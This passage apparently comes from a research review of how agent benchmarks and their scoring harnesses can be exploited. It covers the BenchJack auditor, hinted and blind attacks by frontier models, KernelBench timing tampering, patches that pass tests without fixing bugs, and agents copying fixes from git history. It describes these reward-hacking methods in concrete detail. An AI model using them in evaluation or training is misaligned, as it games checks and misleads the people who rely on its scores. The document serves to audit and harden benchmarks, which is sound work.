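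In Terminal-Bench's *Harbor-Index*, human reviewers found broken tasks that a model had missed. The project drew on 54 benchmarks, selecting tasks that the best agents usually failed. An auditing model cut 1,311 candidates to 307. Fourteen reviewers with experience in the relevant fields then applied the same criteria to the remaining tasks and rejected about a third as broken. A panel of three senior reviewers chose 100 from the rest.

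Some of the broken tasks were impossible. In GAIA2, a test for general assistants, a supporting program never triggered the events that the task depended on, so every run timed out. Agents could pass other tasks without doing the work. In a task from CRUST-Bench, a programming benchmark, an agent could pass by writing in the expected value of a flag, because the verifier never checked that the computation had run. In later rounds, a model read the transcripts and human reviewers fixed the problems it found. In FeatureBench, for example, stronger models had been copying the reference solution from a clean copy in the agent's container, so reviewers removed that copy.

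| Review | Tasks that people examined | Reviewers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 2024 | 1,699 | Three per task | 500 kept |
| SWE-bench Verified, 2026 | 138 that o3 often failed | At least six per task | About 82 flawed |
| SWE-bench Pro, 2026 | 286 flagged by a filter | Five per task | 249 broken |
| Harbor-Index | 307 that had passed a model's audit | 14 in all, then a panel of three | About a third broken |

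The shares in the last column can't be compared with each other. Except in the 2024 review, the teams started from tasks they had reason to suspect or had already screened, so their results don't show how common flaws are in an ordinary benchmark.

### Attacks that people thought of

People have also looked for exploits in Harbor, the shared harness that runs Terminal-Bench tasks. In March 2026, a user filed issue 974, "Agents gaming the environment container", on Harbor's public issue tracker. Zhong and colleagues drew eight attacks, all devised by people, from that report and an audit by researchers at Berkeley, and write that agents had not used any of the eight in the wild.

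All eight attacks work because the verifier runs in the same container the agent worked in, without checking what the agent left there. Seven tamper with software the verifier needs to run, such as the command shell, the Python interpreter, or the tools that install the testing program. The other leaves a program running after the agent's turn ends, and works only if nothing stops that program before grading begins.

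Models could carry out these attacks once someone had explained them, even if no agent had exploited the weakness before. Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro one attempt, with a hint, at each attack on each of the 77 tasks. Half of the attempts succeeded against the original verifiers. Success rates ranged from 17.1% for one of the attacks on the Python interpreter to 87.3% for the attack that left a program running.

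Zhong and colleagues conclude that some exploits devised by people require creative leaps that agents currently miss, but the gap may be smaller than that suggests. In their own audit, agents told to cheat on a task about configuring a virtual display replaced the program that the verifier used to query the display. People used much the same idea, but they seem to have applied it to the tools that every task's verifier depends on, so that one exploit could work on the whole benchmark.

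### Why authors miss flaws in their own tasks

An author who has solved a task soon starts to see their own solution as the only one. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain this with two ideas from psychology. *Solution fixation* is the tendency to stay anchored to a solution one already has. The *curse of knowledge* is the difficulty of imagining not knowing something one knows. Together, they lead authors to leave their own choices out of the instructions and to write tests that fit their own implementation.

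Bercovich describes the same process from the reviewer's side. The task author builds the verifier backwards from one answer instead of deriving it from the instruction. He compares some tasks based on invented data to a cipher that looks simple but only its inventor can solve. To test for this, he temporarily adds hints to the instruction, including the name of the method. If an agent can then pass, the verifier is at least fair to people who choose that method. If the agent still fails, the verifier needs a closer look.

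Expertise doesn't keep authors from making mistakes and may make mistakes more likely. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, argue that experts in a field are the least likely to spell out their assumptions. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, went through several rounds of checking by its creators and nine subject experts. Tu and colleagues then used language models to compare the parts of each task with one another and found 12 defects, all of which the benchmark's creators confirmed. In one task, the instruction specified one file of heart recordings and the reference solution read another. In another task, the instruction called for drugs in a chemical notation, but the verifier searched for their ordinary names.

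Fixation could explain mistakes like these, but so could carelessness, since a wrong file name is easy to overlook in a long document. Tu and colleagues suggest fixation as an interpretation but did not test it. It also explains false rejects better than exploits. An author fixed on one solution will tend to reject other honest ones, but an author can miss a cheat simply by never thinking about cheating. Bercovich believes that experts in a field usually don't think about it, because anticipating how an agent might game a task is a separate skill from knowing the subject.

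### What the reviews cost

OpenAI doesn't report the hours or cost of its audits, but the number of reviews gives some idea of their size. Three engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, for a total of 5,097 reviews. The 2026 audits required at least 828 reviews for SWE-bench Verified and 1,430 for SWE-bench Pro, not counting the second team's checks or the escalated disagreements.

Bercovich reports that Terminal-Bench contributors spent thousands of hours developing and reviewing hundreds of tasks. Some of the best tasks took months of discussion and well over forty hours of combined work by the author and a reviewer, both part-time. Those figures include writing the tasks, so the review alone took less time.

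The clearest figure for how long transcripts take to read comes from Terminal-Bench's work on Harbor-Index, where six reviewers labelled 200 transcripts in two independent passes. Each reading took about ten minutes, for a total of around 66 hours. The reviewers were classifying why agents had failed, and they agreed so rarely that the team abandoned the categories. About 30% of the tasks needed expertise outside computer science to understand the instructions. Deciding whether an agent cheated may be quicker, or slower if the agent hid what it did. At ten minutes each, one exploit attempt on each of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks would take one reader about 15 hours to check. Three attempts per task, with two people reading each transcript, would take about 89 hours.

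## What happens when a strong model is told to break the harness?

A reviewer can judge whether a task's tests are fair by reading it closely, but only an attack shows whether the harness can withstand one. Language models can now plan and run such attacks. BenchJack, the automated auditor that beat four of the benchmarks on Zhu and colleagues' list, attacks a whole benchmark at once. Other researchers have used models to attack one task at a time, which finds different flaws.

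### How BenchJack works

BenchJack is a program that leads a coding agent through a fixed series of prompts. Wang and colleagues used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for their published audit, which has three main stages.

The first is *reconnaissance*, in which the agent reads the benchmark's code to learn how runs are scored. It looks for the script that starts an official evaluation, the grading functions, the files that hold tasks and answers, and the environment in which the tested agent works. It then marks every point where something the tested agent produced reaches the scoring code. It also lists every task by name so that it can later record which tasks a flaw affects.

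Next, in the *flaw scan*, the agent marks each of the eight classes of flaw as present, absent or uncertain, citing the file and line. For each flaw it records the affected tasks and one of four severity levels. Ordinary code-scanning tools speed this up, for example by finding every place where a grader executes text as code. The agent treats their output as leads, because the tools raise false alarms and miss most mistakes in logic.

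The last stage is *exploit construction*, in which the agent writes an exploit, runs it on the benchmark, and revises it to cover as many tasks as possible. Wang and colleagues insist on this stage because scores are easier to verify than findings. People can argue about whether a folder the agent can read matters, but not about a script that gets full marks on every task without attempting any.

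### What counts as an exploit

An attacker who could edit the grader beforehand would always win, so Wang and colleagues limit what the exploit may do. It must start the benchmark through the official entry point, leave the benchmark's files unchanged until the run begins, and work through the benchmark's default agent scaffold, or a minimal one if none exists. It may use only information that a model could see during a run and actions that a model could take. It may not recall memorised answers, download files, or rely on the evaluator misconfiguring something.

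The exploit usually replaces the real language model with a script that sends prepared replies to the scaffold. A perfect score therefore proves only that the flaw exists, as was the case with the nine-line SWE-bench file.

A second prompt tells the agent to check its exploit against the rules and repair any breach. This is a weak safeguard because the same kind of agent wrote the exploit, and two of the ten published exploits strain the rules. On WebArena, the tested agent and the model judge send their requests to the same address, so the stand-in for the model also answered as the judge and approved its own work. A real evaluation would use a real model as the judge. The exploit might well have satisfied that judge too, because it had read the reference answers from a file that the agent's browser could open, but the run didn't test that.

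The MLE-bench exploit breaks the rules by downloading data. The benchmark hides the answers to its machine-learning competitions, but it splits the public data the same way every time, so anyone with the original data can rebuild the hidden part. MLE-bench's containers have internet access, so a normal agent could do this if the evaluator leaves the connection open.

### Ten benchmarks

BenchJack built a working exploit for all ten benchmarks, and Wang and colleagues describe the scores on nine as near-perfect.

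| Benchmark | Tasks passed without doing them | What the harness wrongly trusted |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | Test results that a file in the patch can change |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | A results parser that the patch's code can replace |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | Tools in the agent's container, used to install the test program |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | Text and files from the agent's machine |
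| WebArena | 812 of 812 | A browser that can open the answer files |
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | A reward file that the agent can write |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | Agent code run inside the grader's own process |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | The secrecy of answers that public data gives away |
| SkillsBench (coding skills) | 79 of 88 | Test programs that the agent can replace |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | Answers that the grader runs as code |

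The nine SkillsBench tasks that were not exploited escaped only because their containers failed to load. AgentBench did better because it has separate graders for several kinds of task, and the exploit worked only on the database tasks. Wang and colleagues list Terminal-Bench as having 89 tasks but report 241 successes out of 241, presumably on a different release.

Most of the 219 flaws that BenchJack reported affected either a single task or every task in the benchmark. Relatively few came from poor isolation, but one such flaw usually made every task exploitable. Gaps in scoring logic and graders that run the agent's input were more common, and they usually required a different exploit for each task.

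Some OSWorld tasks are impossible by design, and the right response is to report failure. The verifier checked only that the agent's last action was to report failure, so an agent could pass 30 tasks by giving up immediately. In another task, the grader executed text that it had fetched from the agent's machine. Only that task had the flaw, but code running inside the grader could rewrite the score of every later task.

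The number of flaws in a benchmark is a poor guide to how far to trust it. Thirty loopholes that each affect one task in a set of 500 can inflate a score by at most six percentage points, while a single flaw in the code that every task uses can make the whole score meaningless. A reviewer with little time should therefore start with that shared code.

The 219 findings are also less certain than the ten exploits. BenchJack marks each flaw as detected but not yet verified, and only the flaws that the exploits used are supported by a score. Wang and colleagues also offer a lighter version of BenchJack, a set of instructions that existing coding agents can load, and warn that it can report flaws that don't exist. This version includes sample attacks on SWE-bench, WebArena and Terminal-Bench, so running it on those three would not test whether a model can find the flaws unaided. The prompts used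 for the published results list the eight classes without these samples.

Five of BenchJack's six creators had published a precursor to it, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, in April 2026. According to Zhong and colleagues, it describes seven attack patterns that succeeded almost every time across eight benchmarks. It is also the Berkeley audit that was the source of some of their eight Terminal-Bench attacks.

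### Attacking one task at a time

Zhong and colleagues tested how many of 1,968 command-line tasks were vulnerable to a blind attack. The tasks came from five collections, including two versions of Terminal-Bench. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 each task's instruction and told them to find a shortcut past the verifier instead of solving the task.

The attackers passed the verifier 4,848 times, sometimes by actually doing the task. A language model read every passing run and classed 75% as hacks, which left 3,632 runs on 323 tasks, or 16% of the tasks. SETA, a collection of environments for command-line agents, supplied 238 of these tasks, and the Terminal-Bench family supplied the other 85. Zhong and colleagues released the tasks and runs as the Terminal Wrench dataset, though the title of the dataset's paper gives the number of environments as 331.

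Many of the hacks worked because the verifier looked for a sign of the work and not the work itself:

- One task asked for a setting that makes a service wait for its data disk. The agent wrote the setting as a comment, which the computer ignores, and the verifier found the text it was searching for.
- In another, the agent had to write a script that diagnoses failing disks from raw data. The names of the test files said which disks were healthy, so the script read the names.
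- A third task asked for repairs to a faulty program that copies disk images. The agent deleted the program and put in one line that makes a second name for the same file. The verifier compared the "copy" with the original and found them identical.

Closing one loophole often leaves others on the same task. On the task about configuring a virtual display, agents found three unrelated loopholes. They replaced the program that reports the display's settings, installed empty packages with the right names, and started a dummy process that looked like the real display server.

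The judge decides how many of these passes count, so its accuracy matters. Zhong and colleagues checked by hand the first 49 tasks on which it had found a hack, and agreed with it on all 49. Even if those tasks were a random sample, which they may not resemble, the judge's false-alarm rate could be as high as about 6%, or around 20 of the 323 tasks. The check also covered only tasks where the judge had found a hack, so it can't show how many hacks the judge mislabelled as honest solutions. In a later experiment, the judge labelled five ordinary solutions as illegitimate. Zhong and colleagues reviewed them and called one a mistake and four borderline.

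This audit found 13 hackable tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, whereas BenchJack's single exploit passed every Terminal-Bench task it ran on. The audit's lower count reflects what an agent is likely to find when it looks for a shortcut on the task it was given. BenchJack had the verifier's code and looked for a weakness that all the tasks shared.

A model can know how an attack works and still fail to carry it out. BenchJack's Terminal-Bench exploit tampers with the tool that downloads the test program. The same attack is one of the eight that people had devised, and in Zhong and colleagues' hinted attacks, Gemini 3.1 Pro got it to work only 31.9% of the time. BenchJack could run its exploit, see where it failed and try again.

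### When the attacker won't attack

An attack can also fail because the model refuses to cheat. Researchers seem to anticipate this in their prompts. BenchJack tells the model that it is a security auditor, and Zhong and colleagues explain in their KernelBench prompt that the experiment is meant to make benchmarks more robust. They don't report how often a model refused anyway.

According to the judge, about a fifth of Gemini 3.1 Pro's successful blind attempts on Terminal-Bench solved the task honestly. Leaving them out lowers the attack success rate to 31.5% of attempts and 46.8% of tasks.

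A table of successful hacks doesn't distinguish a refusal from an honest solution, because neither adds to the count. A task can therefore seem secure because the attacking model was unwilling to hack it, and a developer's less reluctant model may later do so. Using models from three companies, as Zhong and colleagues did, reduces this risk. Reporting refusals separately would show how large the risk is.

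### What reading the verifier adds

The clearest case of an exploit that blind attackers missed comes from KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU code. It scores a submission by its speedup, which is the time a reference program takes divided by the time the submission takes. A submission can inflate this number by appearing faster or by slowing down the reference.

On task 046, which averages blocks of three-dimensional data, a source-aware attacker slowed the reference. The verifier ran the submission and the reference in the same process and did not protect the reference from tampering. The attacker's code found the reference in memory and made it do pointless calculations before each measurement. The verifier reported a speedup of 93,862 times.

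Zhong and colleagues point out that a blind attacker could have reached this idea by thinking about the formula. None did in 49 blind attempts on the task, while source-aware attackers used it successfully twice. The comparison isn't clean, because Zhong and colleagues don't say how many source-aware attempts they made, and those attackers could also read summaries of earlier failures. Blind attackers also found other ways to cheat. On task 001, which uses the same verifier, Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated successfully in 76% of its blind attempts.

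An attacker that can read the verifier's code can also find exploits that no ordinary agent would, such as overwriting an internal variable whose name appears only in that code. Zhong and colleagues told their attackers not to use a weakness if there was "near-zero chance" of discovering it without the code. The attacker has to judge that chance itself, and a weakness that looks obscure today may be easy for a later model to guess.

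### Checking whether the exploit is really wrong

A verifier that accepts wrong work does more harm in training, because it rewards the model for producing that work. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examines how often the tests in such environments accept a wrong patch. Most of Rajan's attacks used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whose format many training sets share.

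The attacker, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, was given the bug report, the tests that had to start passing, and the first 30 lines of the developers' own fix. It was prompted to write up to three patches that would pass without solving the problem. Rajan ran the 127 patches with high enough stated confidence through the normal scoring harness, and 25 of them passed, on 14 of the 49 tasks.

The first version of the paper, in June 2026, reported those 14 tasks as a rate of 28.6%. The revised version checks whether each passing patch is wrong. It first compares the patch's text with the developers' fix. Then another model writes a small program that runs the patch and the fix on 6 to 12 inputs and compares the results. On three of the 14 tasks, the only "exploits" were the developers' fix itself, so the rate fell to 22.4%.

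These false alarms become much more common when the attacker can't see the fix. Rajan repeated the experiment with the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, with and without the 30 lines. Without them, 28 of its 91 passing patches matched the real fix, compared with 6 of 141 with them. The attacker sometimes identified these patches as real fixes, and labelled one "minimal true fix". When a bug needs only a small change, the shortest patch that passes the tests may be the right one. The model may also have remembered the fix from its training data.

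| Attacker | Saw part of the fix? | Tasks that accepted a patch behaving differently from the fix | Tasks where it differed on a case in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | Yes | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, average of three runs | No | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The tests were the same in every row, so these percentages depend on more than the benchmark. A reviewer who already has the answers can reasonably show the attacker part of the fix, but a model in training wouldn't have it, and 32.0% is closer to that situation. The last column is stricter because a patch can differ from the developers' fix and still be acceptable, if it differs only on cases the report never mentioned.

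Some of the patches were plainly cheating. One checked whether either of two particular test functions was running and behaved correctly only then. Another returned the text the test expected, whatever the input. These two patches don't rely on a flaw in how the harness runs the tests, so blocking the added configuration file in SWE-bench would not stop them.

Rajan's sample comes from only two of SWE-bench's 12 projects, but the audit was cheap. The first round of attacks cost $1.43 in model fees. Three runs of attacks cost $10.18, and the programs that compared the patches cost $4.18, plus a few hours of computing. The cost was low partly because people read very little. A person read the 25 passing patches from the first attacker, but none of the 179 from Sonnet 5.5 that behaved differently from the fix.

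Rajan also tested whether real agents do suspiciously well on the flagged tasks. Across 134 public submissions, models had a pass rate 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could cheat on in its first run than on other tasks of the same difficulty. The gap was almost as large, at 27.1 points, for all the tasks on which Sonnet 5.5 had got any patch accepted, right or wrong, so most of it reflects how easy a task is to pass rather than cheating. Pooling three runs of attacks left a modest extra effect, which randomly chosen sets of passable tasks would match about 1.4% of the time.

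### Newer benchmarks and the flaws attackers missed

Rajan then attacked four benchmarks from 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, usually once blind and once with the tests visible. He counted a hack only if the patch or output failed an additional check that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks hacked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (programming) | 112 | 9 |
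| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 was released after an OpenAI audit judged about 30% of the original broken. According to Rajan, its maintainers spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. Even so, one attacker with two attempts per task could cheat on 23 tasks, almost a quarter of Rajan's sample. One task was to rewrite search queries, and the tests accepted a program that was a table of the 16 queries they contained. On another 35 tasks a patch passed, but Rajan's checks could not determine whether it was correct, so 23 is a minimum.

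The two Terminal-Bench releases held up better, and every successful attack on them came from an attacker that had read the verifier. Rajan also told the attacker to target the harness of Terminal-Bench 4.1. One attack succeeded, using a mathematical proof that could switch off part of its own checking. No attack worked on the test program or the reward file, which were the weaknesses BenchJack had used on the older release. However, this was a light test, because the attacker had only one attempt per task, while BenchJack could keep revising.

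For the science tasks, Rajan also used a more persistent attacker, which had up to an hour per task and was told to try at least three kinds of attack. It scored zero on all 61 tasks it finished. The prompt forbade it to read the tests or tamper with the grading, so this result covers only shortcuts within the tasks.

Rajan also used a much simpler method, corrupting the reference solution's correct outputs in known ways, such as by scaling the numbers, adding noise or shuffling the rows. A script made 780 corrupted outputs for 40 tasks and ran them through the real verifiers, without using a language model. The verifiers for five tasks accepted clearly wrong results. One checked only the number of rows and the smallest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations it should have checked were blank. Neither of Rajan's attackers had found the flaws in any of the five. Attackers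 look for an easier way to pass, and a correct answer with some numbers changed is rarely easier to produce than the correct answer itself.

### Wrong answers that nobody asked for

Rajan examined 873 runs from the training data for SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, to see what verifiers have already rewarded when nobody told the agent to cheat. The data's creators had kept each run because its patch passed the tests. When he ran the patches beside the known fixes, 169 (19.4%) gave a different result from the fix on a case that the task described.

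Most of those differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A model reviewer flagged 60 of the 169 patches as wrong, which is 6.9% of the runs. The rate is 6.4% counting only patches that a second model also flagged, and 10.5% counting patches that either model flagged. One of the wrong patches recognised the random numbers that the tests used and looked up prepared answers. Another removed two security checks from a login service. The comparison programs for this audit cost $45.88.

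*TestJack* (2026), co-written by three of BenchJack's creators, applies a related check to benchmark results. For each passing run, it writes new tests for requirements the patch may have missed. It keeps only the tests that the reference solution passes, and rejects the pass if the patch fails any of them. The paper also tries a cheaper version that uses random selection. Rajan reports that TestJack rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing runs on five benchmarks.

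DeepSWE supplied 2,848 of those runs, nearly two thirds, and TestJack rejected 43.5% of them, compared with about 19% across the other four benchmarks combined. DeepSWE uses hand-written tests for tasks that its designers created from scratch, while SWE-bench takes its tests from existing projects. Careful authorship evidently didn't protect DeepSWE from this kind of audit.

In his own review of DeepSWE, Rajan compared 1,344 passing patches from the five best models with the reference solutions and confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. But 542 of the patches, about 40%, behaved differently from the reference on something the instructions required. The two audits used different models and runs, so the similarity between this 40% and the other audit's 43.5% may be a coincidence. Still, it suggests that the audits differ more on which departures from the reference are errors than on how often patches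 depart from it.

TestJack rejects a pass if the patch fails a new test. Rajan required two models to classify the patch as wrong independently, and then a strict review by a model. The two models agreed that 47 patches were wrong, of which the review confirmed 12, classified 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. Rajan describes his 0.9% as a lower limit, and TestJack's figure is probably too high if its new tests sometimes require more than the instructions do. Deciding between the two figures would take people who know the projects well enough to say which behaviour the instructions allow, and no person labelled any of Rajan's cases.

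## Can bounties and public reports find what a review team misses?

Benchmark developers can also offer a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the faults they find. Even without payment, users sometimes report flaws on a project's public issue tracker, as one did with Harbor. Outsiders did not build the benchmark, so they are less likely to share its developers' assumptions.

### A bounty for wrong answers

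Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions released in January 2025 by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. It tests a model's knowledge and reasoning rather than its ability to act as an agent. A language model marks each reply by comparing it with a reference answer. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics, wrote the questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes. Expert reviewers looked at 13,000 of the 70,000 submissions, and 2,700 questions became public.

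A month after the launch, the organisers opened a bounty for errors. The terms published by Scale AI offered rewards for major errors in the questions and answers, but not for typos. Participants had to report errors privately through a form, and anyone who posted an error elsewhere lost the right to a reward for it. If several people found the same error, the first to report it could claim the reward. The terms did not specify reward amounts, and the organisers alone decided whether a report deserved payment. They closed the bounty on March 21, 2025.

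According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers removed every error that participants had correctly flagged. They also removed questions that a model could easily answer by searching the web, and replaced some of the removed questions from a reserve, which left 2,500. Scale Labs doesn't give the number of valid reports or the total paid. We can't work out the number of valid reports from the drop from 2,700 to 2,500 questions, because the organisers made all these changes together. Models scored about the same on the new version as on the old one.

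Eleven months after the bounty closed, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published *HLE-Verified*, a re-check of all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists judged each question and answer, several models attempted the question repeatedly, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Some of the corrections affected only the worked solution, which is not used in scoring.

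The models' results give an idea of how many corrections affected scoring. GPT-5.2 scored 9.95 percentage points higher on the corrected exam as a whole, and 38.04 points higher on the questions whose wording or answer Zhai and colleagues had changed. If those questions account for the whole gain, they made up about 26% of the exam. The same calculation also gives about 26% for four of the other six models in the comparison.

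The bounty therefore seems to have left many errors behind, though some of the corrections are debatable. One question concerned a technique in which a small "draft" model proposes words and a larger model accepts or rejects them. It asked what share of the words should be accepted, on average, if both models are the same. The original answer was slightly less than all of them, because the hardware rounds the two models' calculations differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly all of them, which is right in theory, but the question's author could argue that the question was meant to test the effect of rounding. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) estimates that experts disagree about 15.4% of the public questions. It also notes that the rate depends on the method. On a health-focused subset, the rate rises from 18% to 25% if one expert's objection is enough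 to count a question as disputed.

A bounty produces reports only on the questions someone chooses to examine. To show that a graduate chemistry answer is wrong, a person has to solve the problem, and the bounty's terms didn't guarantee payment for that work. Zhai and colleagues went through every question, which probably explains much of the difference. The Center for AI Safety now continually corrects a separate version of the exam, HLE-Rolling, using outside feedback and its own checks. It released the latest update on September 17, 2026.

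The bounty covered the exam's content but not the program that marks it. A participant who found wording that made the marking model accept a wrong answer would probably have had no claim to a reward.

### Flaws that people reported for nothing

In September 2025, users reported in issue 465 on SWE-bench's public tracker that agents could find the fixes for some bugs in the history of the code they were fixing. SWE-bench's maintainers had written code to hide later changes, but some remained, and an agent could find them by listing the changes on every branch. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4 found that a later version of PyTest had already fixed the bug it was working on, and decided to apply the same fix.

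SWE-bench had been in use for at least 20 months by then, counting from its paper's acceptance at a leading machine-learning conference in January 2024. SWE-bench Verified was about a year old. Neither the engineers who screened its problems nor the maintainers, who had read many transcripts, had caught the flaw. The maintainers explained that only recent models seemed to use the loophole, and only in a small fraction of runs. That estimate came from a quick preliminary search, and they had no automatic way to check older runs.

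Outsiders found the flaw by reading what agents did, after the agents had begun to use it. Like other monitoring, this came too late for the scores already published. In response, the maintainers repaired the containers and started work on a website where anyone can browse the runs.

Fixing the official containers did not fix the copies people had already downloaded. IQuestLab, a Chinese AI developer, first reported a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified for its 2026 coding model. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a blog review, IQuestLab had used outdated containers in which the model could still reach later changes. It reran the test in the official environment and corrected the score to 76.2%. The flaw had been public for at least three months. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 77.2% and GPT-5.1 76.3%, so the correction moved IQuestLab's model from first to third among the three.

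Poolside, a company that develops coding models, found the same flaw in a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and described it in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*. After the company cleaned up the local copy of the project, its agents looked for the solution on GitHub, which hosts the original code. On one task, an agent tried to download the history of Django, a popular web framework, and search it for the feature it had to repair.

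Evaluators can close both routes for themselves. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* says that the research group deletes all history after the date of the original bug report and allows no network access in its own runs. But a repair protects only the evaluator who makes it, unless a public report lets everyone else who runs the benchmark make it too.

### Terms for a bounty on scoring code

A bounty for exploits would need a clearer target than "major errors". One example is OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025), which offered rewards for jailbreaks, prompts that make a model answer questions it should refuse. OpenAI named one model and ten biology and chemistry questions. It offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got all ten answered from a clean chat, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several prompts.

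The organisers of a bounty on a scoring harness would name one release and everything in it that turns a run into a score, including the container, the network rules and the log parser. They would exclude cheating by an agent's developer. A valid exploit would be a script that earns full marks on named tasks without doing them. Wang and colleagues' rules for BenchJack's exploits would work here with little change.

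Demanding a working script would also reduce the number of worthless reports, a serious problem for bounties on ordinary software. MakePlans, a software company, closed its programme after a flood of low-quality submissions, which it blamed on automated scanners, AI-written text and reports about issues unrelated to its systems (*Bug bounty*). Organisers of a harness bounty can run the script and see whether it scores. A person still has to confirm that the script cheats because, as Rajan found, the shortest patch that passes the tests is sometimes the right fix.

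Pay is harder to set. 0DIN's *AI Bug Bounty*, a Mozilla-backed programme for attacks on AI systems, pays $500 for a low-severity finding and $2,500 for a medium one. A benchmark could copy those amounts or pay for each task an exploit works on. In a benchmark with 200 tasks, one participant might find a flaw in the shared test program that affects all of them, while another finds weak tests on 11 separate tasks. Paying per task would give the first participant 200 payments and the second 11.

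| Report | $100 for each task opened | $2,500 for a shared flaw, $500 for a flaw in one task |
|---|---|---|
| One flaw in shared code, 200 tasks | $20,000 | $2,500 |
| Weak tests on 11 tasks | $1,100 | $5,500 |

Paying by task could use up a small budget on one report. Paying by flaw gives more than twice as much for 11 loopholes that together can add at most 5.5 percentage points to a score as for the one flaw that makes every score meaningless. It might be better to pay according to how many points an exploit can add, up to a fixed maximum.

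Under either rule, participants could make easy money with a language model, because Rajan's attacks cost so little. Organisers should therefore run the cheap attacks themselves and refuse to pay for anything those attacks find, as the terms for Humanity's Last Exam ruled out errors that the organisers already knew about. Before the bounty opens, they could publish a digital fingerprint of their list of known exploits, to prove that they didn't add to it later. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The money would then go to exploits that models tend to miss, such as the eight attacks on Harbor that people devised.

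Those eight attacks also show why duplicates are hard to define. A participant could submit eight different scripts, but one repair, grading in a separate container, would stop them all. If the organisers treat reports closed by the same repair as duplicates, they avoid paying eight times, but nobody has a reason to look for a second route. If they then make a narrow repair that blocks only the first route, the others may stay open and unreported. They could pay a smaller sum for each further route until the repair is ready. They should record duplicates in any case, because the overlap between participants' reports helps estimate how many flaws nobody has found.

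Private reporting is better justified for flaws in scoring code than for wrong answers in an exam. A published exploit gives a hint to any agent that reads it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro often needed only a hint to carry out the attacks on Harbor. The terms for Humanity's Last Exam asked participants to stay silent until the organisers had "a reasonable time" to act. But while a flaw stays secret, other people go on publishing scores from a harness that its maintainers know is broken. A fixed deadline for disclosure would limit this, and in the meantime the maintainers could warn users that a serious flaw exists without describing it.

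The organisers also have to decide what to do about scores already published. The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam moved theirs to a "Legacy" section under a different name, so that nobody would compare them with scores on the corrected exam. If organisers have kept the transcripts, they could search them for uses of an exploit and rerun the affected tasks. If a flaw leaves no trace in a transcript, a new run is the only safe option. IQuestLab's correction of 5.2 points shows that a new run can change a ranking.

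### Where the comparison with software fails

Software companies usually run bounties on products that already earn money and stay open to attack for years. Many benchmark teams are small academic groups. Bounty hunters choose where to spend their time, and in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), researchers asked them to list everything that makes them pick or abandon a programme, including their relations with the organisers. A benchmark that offers little money and reserves the right to pay nothing would probably struggle to attract them. But a benchmark team could offer other rewards, such as the chance for people who break its harness to become co-authors of the paper, as the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam did for question writers.

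Timing is a bigger obstacle, because teams often publish a harness only when they publish the first scores. A public bounty then can't start until people are already relying on the results. Humanity's Last Exam opened its bounty a month after its first scores came out. To get the benefit earlier, a team would have to show the unreleased code to a small group who agree to keep it secret, much as OpenAI made participants apply before they could test GPT-5. A small group brings fewer points of view than the public, and each new member is another person who could leak the tasks. The team could lower that risk by sharing the harness with only a few sample tasks. The group could then find flaws in the shared code, but not weak tests in the withheld tasks.

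## Why must a harness be attacked again after each repair?

A repair to the harness can block the script that exposed a flaw without fixing the flaw, or it can make the verifier reject honest work. Rerunning that script won't detect either mistake.

### One repair, then a fresh attack

Wang and colleagues measured how often repaired harnesses could still be exploited, using the ten benchmarks that BenchJack had beaten. They gave Claude Code each working exploit and BenchJack's list of flaws, and had it repair the harnesses. The old exploits then failed on almost all of the benchmarks. But when BenchJack audited the repaired harnesses, it built a new exploit for every one.

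| Benchmark | Original exploit | New exploit after one repair | What the repaired harness still trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 17 of 17 | 17 | A reward file written before grading |
| MLE-bench | 74 of 75 | 74 | The secrecy of answers that public data gives away |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 | 79 | Replacement test programs above a certain size |
| Terminal-Bench | 241 of 241 | 228 | The command shell in the agent's container |
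| SWE-bench Verified | 500 of 500 | 400 | Project code that runs when the tests load it |
| NetArena | 5,000 of 5,030 | 3,487 | A software library that the agent's code can alter |
| AgentBench | 300 of 903 | 135 | Programs in the agent's container |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 of 731 | 171 | Configuration files in subfolders |
| OSWorld | 369 of 369 | 29 | A report of failure after three other actions |
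| WebArena | 812 of 812 | 52 | A short answer anywhere in a long reply |

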